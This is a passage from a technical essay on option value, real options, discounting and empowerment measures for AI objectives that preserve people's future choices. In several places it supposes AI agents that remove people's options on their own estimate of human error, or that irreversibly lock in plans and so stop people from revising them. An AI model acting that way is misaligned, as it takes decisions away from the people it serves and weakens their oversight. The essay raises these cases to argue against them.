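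A designer chooses this kind of curvature when writing an objective, perhaps without noticing. A score in bits, for example, is logarithmic in the number of goals, so α = 1. If the number of goals replaced consumption in this model, the prospect of learning would make an agent with that score more cautious only where the irreversibility constraint could bind. Real settings will not match the model that closely, but this result is a reason to test how an agent's caution changes with what it expects to learn.

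### When waiting loses the opportunity

So far the opportunity to act has always survived the wait. MichaelA points out that delay often erodes the benefits of an action gradually, and sometimes misses the only period in which anyone could have taken it. Suppose that waiting in the example loses the chance to develop with probability q, and that losing it is worth 0. Waiting then yields 5δ(1−q), which is more than the 2 from developing now only if

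$$\delta(1-q) > 0.4$$

At δ = 0.9, waiting stops being worthwhile once q exceeds about 0.56. At δ = 1 the limit is 0.6, so no discount factor makes waiting worthwhile if q is any higher, because the option will probably be gone.

A small risk at each step can have the same effect. If the opportunity has a 1% chance of disappearing at each step and the answer takes 100 steps, the opportunity survives the wait only about 37% of the time. Waiting is then worth at most 1.83, even with γ = 1. A designer who responded to slow answers by raising γ would only make the agent wait for opportunities that are unlikely to last.

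Inaction can also do harm. Suppose that with probability q the wait ends in a loss of 10 instead of 0, perhaps because a leak the agent could have repaired keeps spreading. Waiting then yields 5δ − 15δq, and at δ = 0.9 it is worse than developing now once q exceeds about 0.19. If the loss were permanent, developing now would protect against it, and waiting would carry the risk of irreversible harm usually associated with acting.

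### Options that people may misuse

Another objection to preserving options is that someone may use them badly. Keeping a dangerous technology available, for example, keeps its misuse possible. Suppose the person who makes the second decision gets it wrong with probability m, developing when development is worth −10 and holding back when it is worth +10. Waiting is then worth 5δ(1−2m). At δ = 0.9, this is worse than developing now once m exceeds about 0.28, half the corresponding limit for q. The limit is lower because a wrong decision can cause the loss as well as forgo the gain, while a lost opportunity only forgoes the gain.

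One reply is that acting now still risks a bad decision, made by someone who knows less than a later decision-maker would. In the example, developing at once leads to the −10 outcome half of the time, and nobody can respond. A permanent ban on development would prevent misuse and is worth 0, but it is better than waiting only if the later decision-maker does worse than a coin toss (m above one half).

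This reply is weaker when the worst possible loss is much larger than the best possible gain. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, waiting would have a negative value once m exceeded about 1%, and a ban would be the best of the three courses. So the objection is sound for options whose misuse would be catastrophic, but it doesn't justify reducing people's options in general. The preferences that Dekel and colleagues describe are similarly selective, since a person who wants the cigarettes gone can still want a full refrigerator.

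An AI system deciding whether to remove the options itself would also need a precise estimate of m. With the larger loss, raising that estimate from 0.5% to 1.5% changes the best choice from keeping the option to destroying it. Few agents could estimate human error that precisely, and a system that overestimated it would always have a reason to take decisions away from people. A decision to remove an option permanently should therefore stay with people, who can at least dispute the estimate.

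### What to check before treating inaction as safe

An agent should first predict what will happen while it does nothing. In the climate case, adopting no policy means continuing to emit, so the agent has to compare what becomes permanent if it waits with what becomes permanent if it acts. Later designs that measure side effects against a baseline of inaction face a version of this problem. The agent should also ask whether any information it is likely to receive would change its decision.

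The agent then needs three probabilities: that an answer will arrive in time, that the opportunity will survive until then, and that whoever decides will use the answer well. Doubts that seem harmless separately can be decisive together. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the answer arrives, a 25% chance that the opportunity disappears and a 15% chance that the later decision is wrong. Taken one at a time, with δ = 0.9, each leaves waiting as the better choice. If they are independent and all apply, waiting is worth

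$$5\delta \times 0.75 \times 0.75 \times 0.70 \approx 1.97\,\delta$$

which is less than 2 even when δ is 1. An agent that checked only its time horizon would wait, and it would be wrong to.

The agent should also check whether waiting will provide the information it needs. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, argue that even people who doubt that emissions cause warming have a reason to cut them, since a change in emissions would help to reveal the cause. When information comes from acting, the agent can look for a smaller or more reversible version of the action, which MichaelA calls a pilot. Suppose that in the example the agent can learn what development is worth only by developing. It then learns nothing by waiting, and waiting is worth 0. Developing a tenth of the land gains 0.2 now. If the news is good, the agent develops the rest and gets 10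 next period, and if it is bad, the loss is only 1. The pilot is worth 0.2 + 4.5δ, so it is always better than waiting, and better than developing everything at once whenever δ exceeds 0.4.

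## Real options: how large a gain justifies an irreversible step

In the examples so far, news arrived at one known date and the agent then decided for good. In many choices, though, news keeps coming, and the agent could act this year, in ten years or never. Economists who study business investment say that an agent in this position holds a *real option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly and irreversible step at a time the holder chooses. They found that the holder should wait until the gain reaches a certain multiple of the cost, and that this multiple depends heavily on the holder's time horizon.

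### A project with no deadline

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, begin with a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. The cost includes the recreation that the park would no longer provide. Because building would damage the ecology for good, the benefits should exceed the cost by some margin before the government builds. To calculate the margin, they assume the following:

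- V is the present value of the project's benefits if the holder builds today. The holder knows V today but not what it will be later.
- V grows at an average rate μ per year and fluctuates around that trend. Its volatility σ is the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change.
- Building costs I, which nobody can recover.
- The holder discounts at a rate ρ per year and can wait indefinitely.

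The difference ρ − μ is the *payout rate*, the share of V that the holder gives up each year by not owning the finished project. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, compares it to the rent on an apartment building, which goes to the owner and not to someone who only has the right to build. If the payout rate were zero, the holder would lose nothing by waiting and would never build, however valuable the project became.

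Since the option never expires, the best policy is to build when V first reaches some fixed trigger C. The holder then gains C − I, but at an unknown future date. On average, one dollar received at that date is worth (V/C)^β today, where β is the solution greater than 1 of

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1) + \mu\beta = \rho$$

The policy is therefore worth

$$(C-I)\left(\frac{V}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

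A higher trigger makes the gain larger but postpones it. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives the best trigger:

$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\, I$$

Suppose the discount and payout rates are both 4%, so that V has no trend, and volatility is 20%. Then β is 2, and the holder should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. If V and I are both 1 today, the option is worth 0.22 if the holder builds when V reaches 1.5, 0.25 at 2 and 0.22 at 3. The ordinary rule of building whenever benefits exceed costs is wrong even well above the break-even point. At V = 1.5, building gains 0.50 at once, but waiting until V reaches 2 is worth 0.56.

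In the published 1986 version of their paper, McDonald and Siegel also arrive at a threshold of about two, finding that with realistic numbers the holder should hold off until the project would bring in double what it costs. According to Traeger, Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* brought this kind of analysis to a broad audience.

### Patience raises the threshold, and so does volatility

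At 40% volatility, the threshold rises from 2 to about 3.7 times the cost. If volatility stays at 20% and both rates are 8%, it falls from 2 to about 1.6. Volatility makes waiting more valuable because the holder gains more from a large rise in V but can decline to build if V falls, however far. Impatience makes waiting less valuable because the gains from waiting come later.

The table gives the threshold as a multiple of the cost for a project with no trend. The effective horizon is roughly 1/ρ years.

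| Discount rate | Effective horizon (years) | σ = 10% | σ = 20% | σ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12.5 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.62 |
| 4% | 25 | 1.42 | 2.00 | 3.73 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.00 | 3.73 | 9.90 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.85 | 21.95 | 81.99 |

The gain needed to justify an irreversible step keeps rising, without leveling off, as the horizon grows. A designer who sets the discount factor γ very close to 1 to protect long-run options may get an agent that almost never takes an irreversible step, even a very good one.

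The horizon matters much less if waiting reduces V. Suppose V shrinks by 5% a year on average, perhaps because the problem the project would solve is getting worse. At 20% volatility, the threshold is then 1.33 with a 25-year horizon and only 1.40 with a 1,000-year horizon. An agent that has to be patient therefore also needs a good estimate of how quickly waiting reduces V.

McDonald and Siegel also allow for a constant risk that the opportunity suddenly becomes worthless, and find that this risk has exactly the same effect as a higher discount rate. With a 4% discount rate and 20% volatility, a 4% yearly risk lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.64.

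In Pindyck's results, a higher interest rate raises the threshold, which seems to contradict the table. This happens because Pindyck holds the payout rate fixed, so V has to grow faster when the interest rate rises. With an interest rate of 8% and a payout rate of 4%, the threshold is about 2.8. A designer who lowers γ makes the agent less patient without making anything in the world grow faster, so the table is the better guide.

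The table also takes V and I as given, but the horizon affects both. Suppose the cost is a permanent loss of one unit of value per year. The agent counts this as 25 units at a 4% discount rate and 12.5 at 8%. If the benefit is immediate and volatility is 20%, the agent requires a gain of 50 units at 4% but only about 20.5 at 8%. Halving the horizon cuts the required gain by more than half because it reduces both the measured loss and the multiple.

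In the Everglades case the cost is uncertain too, because nobody knows how much people will value the park in future. The threshold then applies to the ratio of benefit to cost. If both have 20% volatility and move independently, the threshold rises from 2 to about 2.6. If they always rise and fall by the same percentage, it drops to 1, because waiting can't change which is larger.

### Why only bad news matters

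In the earlier example of developing wild land, the size of the good outcome did not affect whether to wait. Bernanke (1980; journal version 1983) showed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that this also holds when news keeps arriving, so only possible bad news is a reason to wait.

In an example from Pindyck, a factory costs $800 and produces one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50 with equal probability. The discount rate is 10%. Building now has a net present value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a net present value of $386, which is $86 more.

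If the good price were $200 instead of $150, both figures would rise by $250 and waiting would still be better by $86. If the bad price were $30 instead of $50, the advantage of waiting would grow to $186. If the bad price were $80, the factory would be worth building at either price, and waiting would be worse by $27.

In Bernanke's version of the rule, the investor should commit only if delay costs more than the expected loss from committing too early, which is the chance that the next news will reveal a mistake multiplied by the average size of that mistake. In the original example, delay costs $27, which is a year's revenue less the saving from paying the $800 later. There is a 50% chance of a mistake that loses $227 in today's money, so the expected loss is $114 and the investor should wait.

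*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) extends the result to profits that keep fluctuating. A regulation that reduces only the profits above the level at which a firm would enter a market doesn't change that level, even though it makes the project less valuable.

Uncertainty that will not shrink soon gives no reason to wait. Bernanke illustrates this with an investor who estimates the chance of success from the share of white marbles in an urn, and adds one marble after each observation, a white one if it was a success. With 5 white marbles out of 10, one success raises the estimate from 50% to about 55%. With 500 out of 1,000, the estimate barely moves, so the investor should be willing to commit more. An agent should likewise base the margin it requires for an irreversible step on how much it still expects to learn.

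In another of Bernanke's examples, energy exporters form a cartel, and investors can't tell whether it will last. They can invest irreversibly in machines that use a lot of energy or in machines that save it. Either investment is certain to earn something and idle money earns nothing, but holding the money until the cartel's future is clearer can still be the best choice. Similarly, when an agent has two irreversible ways to do a task, showing that each is better than doing nothing isn't enough to justify either.

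### Two option values and a disputed proof

The real-option literature developed separately from work on quasi-option value, the gain from waiting so that later information can inform the decision. Fisher (1997; journal version 2000) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two option values are formally equivalent. Fisher's aim was to let environmental economists use the much larger body of results in Dixit and Pindyck's book.

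Dixit and Pindyck define option value as the worth of being able to choose when to act, minus the worth of a now-or-never choice. To prove that this equals quasi-option value, Fisher substituted the benefits of developing or preserving land into their formulas, subtracted one from the other, and cancelled the terms that seemed to appear in both. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*, showed that the proof is flawed. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which is what the holder gains or loses by waiting without learning anything.

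Pindyck's factory shows the difference. The table varies its cost and gives all values in today's dollars.

| | Cost $600 | Cost $800 | Cost $1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 500 | 300 | 0 |
| Wait and learn the price | 477 | 386 | 250 |
| Wait without learning | 455 | 273 | 0 |
| Quasi-option value | 23 | 114 | 250 |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value | 0 | 86 | 250 |
| Better choice | Build | Wait | Wait |

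At a cost of $800, quasi-option value is $114. Waiting without learning loses $27 compared with building now, which leaves a Dixit–Pindyck value of $86. At $1,100 the two values are equal. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, trace the disagreement to what an investor who didn't expect to learn would do. They read Fisher as implicitly assuming that this investor would wait, and Mensink and Requate as considering only the case where the investor would build immediately.

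Traeger's general formula covers both cases. It also covers the case where building now is best, in which the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero but quasi-option value can be positive. The claim that the two values are equivalent was therefore wrong in general. *Information and the concept of option value* had already distinguished quasi-option value from Bernanke's version in 1989.

Both approaches recommend the same action when people apply them correctly, but the difference matters to a designer who wants to charge an agent for giving up an option. If the factory costs $800, the agent sees a gain of $300 from building it. With a charge of $114 or $86, the agent wrongly builds. The correct charge is $386, the full value of the option that building destroys. Pindyck adds this to the price of the factory to get a full cost of $1,186, which exceeds the factory's $1,100 value. A charge equal to quasi-option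 value works only if the agent already compares building now with building later at average prices.

### Using the threshold in an AI objective

Real options theory implies that an agent that penalizes lost options should require a large margin of gain before an irreversible step when much of the uncertainty will soon clear up, and a small one when waiting would lose a lot. A fixed penalty per lost option doesn't make these adjustments. Firms seem to behave roughly as the theory recommends. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* reports that US manufacturing firms invest less when uncertainty is higher, and finds the pattern consistent with irreversible investment.

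The margin should also depend on how hard a step is to undo. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, applies this idea to the timing of AI releases. In the model, a company can make a cheap and easily reversed "patch", such as a fine-tune or a price change, or a costly and less reversible "pivot" to a new base model. The company privately observes the state of its technology. It patches when that state falls to a lower threshold, pivots when it rises to an upper one, and otherwise waits. Buhai predicts that companies will publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release, which outsiders could check against release notes and evaluation reports. Debt should have little effect on when companies patch but could distort when they pivot. The costs of reversal in this model fall on the company and its financiers, so a release that is cheap for the company to reverse could still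 do lasting harm to other people.

The exact threshold is harder to carry over, because the formula assumes that the agent knows V and how it fluctuates. Within the model, misjudging volatility loses only part of the option's value. With a 4% discount rate and no trend, an agent that believes volatility is 20% when it is really 40% acts too early and loses about 14% of that value. The opposite error makes it act too late and lose about 22%.

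Being wrong about how V moves can do more harm. If the good widget price were $300, the factory would be worth $1,850, or 2.3 times its cost, and an agent that had learned to build once the value reached twice the cost would build now. Waiting would still be better by $86, because the bad price would be unchanged.

The model also assumes a single owner who waits, collects the gain and bears any loss. But an AI agent may complete its task sooner by taking an irreversible step that removes other people's options. A multiple of 2 is then of little use until someone decides how to compare the agent's gain with their loss. Waiting may not protect them if a competitor can take the same step first. Pindyck mentions this risk as a reason firms sometimes have to invest quickly.

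Finally, investors can often use a traded asset that rises and falls exactly with the project to calculate what their option is worth, without choosing their own discount rate. No traded asset tracks a person's chance to change careers or a town's chance to restore a wetland. Pindyck notes that without such an asset, and without restrictive assumptions about people's preferences, no theory determines the correct rate. For a project whose value has no trend and 20% volatility, choosing a discount rate of 1% instead of 4% raises the threshold for investing from 2 to 3.7 times the project's cost.

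## Discounting options that lie far in the future

An option that people could use in 200 years keeps less than 0.05% of its weight at a discount rate of 4% a year, and about 14% at 1%. No market price settles the rate, so a designer has to look at the reasons for discounting, some of which don't apply to other people's options.

### Why people discount

Economists usually build a discount rate from several parts. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, in *Declining Discount Rates*, give the standard version, the Ramsey formula:

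$$\rho = \delta + \eta g$$

The rate ρ applies to consumption, or roughly to money. Consumption grows by g a year, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The term δ combines impatience with the chance that a catastrophe leaves nobody to enjoy the benefit. In 2003 the British Treasury used δ = 1.5%, η = 1 and g = 2%, which gives ρ = 1.5% + 1 × 2% = 3.5%.

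Growing wealth accounts for more than half of that rate, but it is a reason to discount money rather than options. A richer person gets less from an extra dollar, but not necessarily less from being able to visit a wild canyon. If future people do have many more options than people today, a score in bits already gives each extra option less weight. Going from two goals to four adds one bit, while going from 1,000 to 1,002 adds about 0.003. Discounting for growth as well would count the same effect twice. Without the growth term, the British rate would be 1.5%, and the effective horizon would lengthen from about 29 years to 67.

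Preferring earlier benefits is harder to defend when the later benefits would go to other people. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination, but he had taken the opposite view in an earlier after-dinner talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) cites the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate and the article a public one. An AI objective can likewise use one discount factor for a person's own wait and another for choices at later dates. People may prefer to reach their own goals soon, but that is no reason to give less weight to the options of someone born in 2150.

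A designer can reasonably discount later people's options for the risk that humanity dies out first. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that a constant discount factor γ suits an agent that dies with probability 1−γ at each step. But people may outlive an AI system by centuries, so the system's own risk of ending is the wrong basis for discounting their options. Suppose its operators have a 10% chance of replacing it each year, while humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out. An option 50 years away has a weight of about 0.005 under the first risk and 0.95 under the second. If the agent can influence the risk of extinction, that risk belongs in its model of the world rather than in the discount factor, because an agent that treated it as a fixed discount would see no benefit in reducing it.

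Discounting is also mathematically convenient because it keeps an infinite sum of bounded rewards finite. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.9999 both do this, so convenience is not a reason to choose one over the other.

### Objections to counting everyone equally

Giving later generations equal weight requires the present one to save a lot. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, objected that equal weights become meaningless when infinitely many generations must share a limited stock, since each equal share would be zero.

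In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans raised a logical difficulty with being neutral about timing. Cai and Nitta explain in *Treating the Future Equally* that the real numbers do not have enough room to score every endless future for someone with this view. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern report in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* that Kenneth Arrow accepted the argument, perhaps reluctantly. They respond that humanity will end at some unknown time. Under two assumptions, a planner can then maximize the expected total welfare of all generations without giving any of them less weight for being born later. This answers Koopmans's objection, but giving generations equal weight remains just as demanding.

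### Why an uncertain rate falls with distance

Nobody knows the yearly risk of extinction, and economists are just as unsure what return capital will earn in 200 years. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that such uncertainty is itself a reason to discount distant dates less steeply. The usual shortcut is to average the possible rates. Weitzman averaged the discount factors instead, and then asked which single rate would give the same result. If the true rate is 1% or 5% with equal chance, the certainty-equivalent rate R for a delay of t years satisfies

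$$e^{-Rt} = \tfrac12 e^{-0.01t} + \tfrac12 e^{-0.05t}$$

| Delay (years) | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Certainty-equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.756 | 2.80% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.344 | 2.13% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.67% |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.00005 | 0.068 | 1.35% |

The equivalent rate falls toward 1%, the lowest rate considered possible, because the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average at long delays. A designer who used the average rate of 3% would give an option 200 years away about one twenty-seventh of the weight it should have.

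The decline in the equivalent rate depends on persistent uncertainty. Cropper and colleagues point out that the equivalent rate would be constant if each year's rate were an independent draw from the same distribution. They also describe official schedules of declining rates. Britain's starts at 3.5% and reaches 2% after 300 years, and France's starts at 4% and reaches 2.2%.

The economist Christian Gollier reversed Weitzman's argument by averaging values at the later date. A dollar invested for 200 years grows to about $7 at 1% and about $22,000 at 5%, or $11,000 on average. By this reasoning, a project that costs a dollar today should pay back at least $11,000 in 200 years, whereas Weitzman's formula requires only about $15. Gollier's equivalent rate for 200 years is about 4.65%, and it rises toward the highest possible rate as the delay lengthens.

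Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the dispute in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* Both calculations had ignored how much an extra dollar would be worth to people under each possible rate. People in the 5% world would be far richer by the later date, so the dollar would matter less to them. Once the planner allows for this, both methods give the same rate, which falls toward the lowest possible one as the horizon lengthens. With logarithmic utility, Weitzman's original formula is exactly right. The proof assumes that the true rate becomes known just after the decision and never changes. Freeman (2010) also sided with Weitzman, showing that Gollier's original criterion can reject projects that would increase expected utility.

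This dispute was about money, which people can move between dates by investing it. The dispute does not arise if the discount rate represents only a risk of extinction. When that risk is either 1% or 5% a year, the chance that anyone will be alive in 200 years is the average of the two survival chances, or 0.068. So Weitzman's formula has a firmer basis when applied to people's options than when applied to money.

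### Planning to keep an option and then destroying it

If an agent restarts a schedule of falling discount rates each time it decides, it can become *time-inconsistent*, changing its plans even though nothing unexpected has happened. Ramsey noticed in 1928 that if people discounted the next fifty years more steeply than later ones, they would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the low rate, but people alive in 2000 would compare them at the high one. Strotz proved that when weights depend only on how far away a date is, a person will keep to earlier plans only if the rate is constant.

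Suppose an agent looks after a wetland and uses the average weights from the table. In year 100 it will have one chance to drain the wetland, for an immediate gain of 50. If it leaves the wetland alone, people in year 150 will have options worth 100. In year 0, the agent values draining at 50 × 0.187, or 9.4, and keeping the wetland at 100 × 0.112, or 11.2, so it plans to keep it. In year 100, draining is worth the full 50, while the options are still 50 years away and worth 34.4, so the agent drains the wetland.

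If the agent could decide every year whether to drain the wetland, the wetland would survive only if the agent chose to keep it every time, because draining it would be permanent. Time inconsistency is therefore especially dangerous when a choice is irreversible.

Lattimore and Hutter worked out which discount functions avoid the problem. They let the agent's weights change with its age, and write the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at date t as d with both labels. The agent is time-consistent exactly when

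$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

The condition lets the agent multiply all its original weights by a constant as it ages, but not change their proportions. A falling rate meets this condition if the weights are attached to calendar dates. In year 100, the agent would then still give year 150 0.112/0.187, or 0.597, times the weight of the current year. Keeping the wetland would be worth 59.7, and the agent would keep it. Lattimore and Hutter also show that small departures from the condition, such as rounding errors, do little harm.

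An agent can satisfy the condition by learning. Suppose the 1% and 5% are the possible yearly chances that the town beside the wetland dies out, in which case nobody would benefit from either choice. After seeing the town survive for 100 years, the agent should raise its probability for the lower risk from 50% to about 98%. It then values the options at 59.7 again. A designer can therefore have the agent estimate the risk and update the estimate, but should not give it a schedule of falling discount rates that restarts at each decision.

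Strotz wrote that someone who expects to break their own plans can commit in advance "by precluding future options", for example by giving the wetland to a trust that nobody can revoke. An AI system that did this would also stop people from changing the plan after they had learned more.

The other strategy is to choose the best plan that one will actually follow, which can bring the loss forward. Suppose the agent could also drain the wetland today for a gain of 10. If it could rely on itself to keep the wetland, it would wait, because keeping it is worth 11.2. But it knows that it will drain the wetland in year 100, which makes waiting worth only 9.4, so it drains the wetland now.

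### Agents that put things off

Time inconsistency can also make an agent postpone a good action forever. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated agents that could take a reward of 4 at any step or follow a six-step route to a reward of 1,000. The agents knew how their world worked and planned ahead with an approximate search. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792, and always following the route earned 33,000.

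No agent with a constant discount factor broke its plans. These agents took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or lower and followed the route when γ was 0.6 or higher. At γ = 0.5 they switched erratically between the two, probably because the search could not distinguish options of such similar value.

The researchers also tried *hyperbolic* discounting, in which the weight of a reward after a delay of n steps is 1/(1+κn). The discount rate falls as n grows, and the agent counts delays from its current step. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at each of the 200 steps to take the small reward once more and then set out for the large one, so it never set out.

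A third set-up, *power* discounting, gives a reward at date t the weight t^(−β), whatever the agent's age. This is time-consistent, and the agent's effective horizon grows as it ages. In the simulation, the agent took small rewards for about 100 steps before gradually switching to the large ones, and earned 15,412. Such an agent would protect long-run options poorly, because it could destroy them before it became patient.

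These settings are not a reliable guide for designers. A direct calculation from the published rewards and formulas shows the power agent and every hyperbolic agent following the route from the start, so the approximate search or the code probably affected the results. An example from Lattimore and Hutter is firmer evidence that an agent can delay forever. The agent can collect a single reward that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as it waits. If it counts only the current step and the next one, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An agent with a constant γ eventually stops waiting. A designer who gives an agent a fixed window of future steps that moves along with it risks the same failure.

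### Leaving out the discount factor

Lattimore and Hutter mention the possibility of not discounting at all, but a plain total then works only if expected rewards shrink in the far future. Path B in the earlier example fails this condition because the person has 1 bit of choice forever, so the total is infinite.

A common way around this is to compare the average reward per step over an endless future. Path A gives 2 bits for three steps and nothing afterwards, so its average is 0, while path B's is 1. The agent takes path B however long path A's rich period lasts. But this criterion ignores anything that lasts only a finite time. An agent could leave people with no options for a million years, then give them 1 bit forever, and still score 1. It would also have no reason to hurry, since one more year of delay never changes the average. And if humanity is certain to end eventually, people's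 average is 0 on every path, so the criterion cannot rank any of them.

Multiplying the discounted total by 1−γ and letting γ approach 1 gives the same average, with the same faults. A stricter criterion requires behaviour to be best at every γ close enough to 1. It rules out the million-year wait, because temporary differences break ties between paths with equal averages. Cai and Nitta use a related approach, the *overtaking criterion*, which adds up undiscounted rewards to a finite date and compares the totals as that date moves further away. Under either criterion, a tiny permanent gain still outweighs any temporary loss, so the agent would give up 10 bits of choice for a million steps to gain 0.001 bits for ever.

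Weighting each date by the chance that humanity survives to see it avoids these faults, because both temporary and permanent losses count. With an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the effective horizon is 1,000 years. A horizon that long can make an agent extremely cautious about irreversible steps, as we saw in the real-options calculations.

### How language models discount

If designers leave the time horizon to a language model's judgement, they get whatever time preferences it acquired in training. In 2025, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o choices between $1,000 immediately and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after delays of 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted its choices closely, while a constant discount rate fitted them poorly. Among the models tested, the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better. If a model restarted such a curve in each conversation, it could make the same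 mistake as the agent with the wetland, but choices made at a single moment can't show whether it would.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured hyperbolic discount rates below 0.005 for language models, against about 0.013 for people. At a daily rate of 0.013, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days, and at 0.005 after 200. The models' discounting was unstable, however. Step-by-step reasoning increased it in a model with 4 billion parameters and decreased it in one with 8 billion.

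They also tested whether 30 models could respect a deadline. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, and only the first could arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model chose the late payment about half of the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

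The researchers could also make the small model favour long-term answers by adjusting its internal activity, which multiplied the odds of such answers by about 3.4. Stronger adjustments made its writing worse.

All of these tests used money. As Ramsey pointed out, someone who can borrow and lend at a given interest rate will discount money at that rate, however much they care about the future. A model that prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a year may still give full weight to the options of people born in 2150. To find out, researchers would have to ask it to choose between options for people living at different dates, including some options that nobody could restore once lost.

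## Measuring how many futures are open: empowerment and POWER, 2005 to 2022

A discount rate sets how much later options count, but an agent also needs a way to measure how many options a state leaves open. Researchers developed two general measures between 2005 and 2022. *Empowerment* measures, in bits, how much control an agent's actions give it over later states. *POWER* measures how well the agent could do on average across many possible goals. Both were designed to measure the agent's own options, although later work has applied empowerment to people. Both need a time horizon, and changing it can reverse which of two states scores higher.

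### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated acting as sending a message, where the agent's actions are the message sent and the resulting state is the message received. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, define the n-step version as

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s)$$

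Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting in state s, and Sₜ₊ₙ is the state after the last action. The mutual information I is the number of bits of information about the actions contained in the final state. The maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences, which makes empowerment the capacity of a communication channel.

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after n steps. Suppose an agent on an open grid must move one cell north, south, east or west at each step. After one step it can be in any of four cells, so its one-step empowerment is 2 bits. There are 16 sequences of two moves, but they end in only nine different cells, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

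Unreliable actions add less empowerment. If one button turns a lamp red and another turns it green, the person pressing them has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button gives the wrong colour 10% of the time, they have 0.53 bits. If each is wrong half the time, they have 0 bits, even though both colours still appear.

Anthony and colleagues tested this with a simulated player on top of a wall, who could drop into a room to the east or west but never climb back. The player chose each room about half the time. When the researchers added a 50% chance in each run that directions in the eastern room would be scrambled, the player chose the western room in all 1,000 runs. A rival algorithm that counted available moves hardly changed its choices.

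Catenacci Volpi and Polani note in *Goal-Directed Empowerment* that, under this measure, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and gets no feedback along the way. In noisy worlds, empowerment can therefore understate the control of an agent that can notice and correct its errors.

### Too few steps and too many

An agent can start in one of two states, X or Y. From X it can move to any of three places, but all three lead to the same end state, which it can never leave. From Y it can move to only two places, but from either one it can go on to any of four permanent end states.

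With n = 1, X has 1.58 bits and Y has 1 bit. With n = 2 or more, X has 0 bits and Y has 2 bits. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore prefers X, where it is about to lose all its choices.

A large n causes a different problem, which is that every state can get the same score. Suppose a building has 64 rooms, the agent can wait in any of them, and it can get from any room to any other within 32 steps. At n = 32 every room scores 6 bits, whether it is next to the main hall or at the end of a long passage. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, found a mostly uniform 32-step empowerment map in their grid world.

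The end state beyond X would still score 0 bits at any n, so a long horizon does not hide a permanent trap once the agent is in it. But a long-horizon score does not show how long people or agents must wait to use their options, so it misses how much freedom they have in the near term. Anthony and colleagues also doubt that a single n suits most worlds, since different parts of a world may need different horizons.

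Raising n does not always make an agent avoid traps, either. In a game Anthony and colleagues based on Pac-Man, three ghosts chased a player whose only goal was to keep its empowerment. With ordinary empowerment, the player survived no longer when they raised n from one step to four. This measure counted a position in which the player was dead as one more reachable state, worth as much as a position with many ways out.

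### Three ways to soften the horizon

Anthony and colleagues proposed *soft-horizon empowerment* as a remedy. The agent works out where each sequence of n actions leads, then roughly forecasts what it could do in m further steps. It groups sequences whose possible futures overlap and picks the sequence in each group with the highest forecast empowerment. In the ghost game, the agent survived longer with one further step (m = 1), and longer still with each increase in m.

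The player also developed an odd habit of waiting until a ghost was directly behind it. This made the ghost predictable and let the player keep the option of choosing when to die, which counts toward empowerment like any other option.

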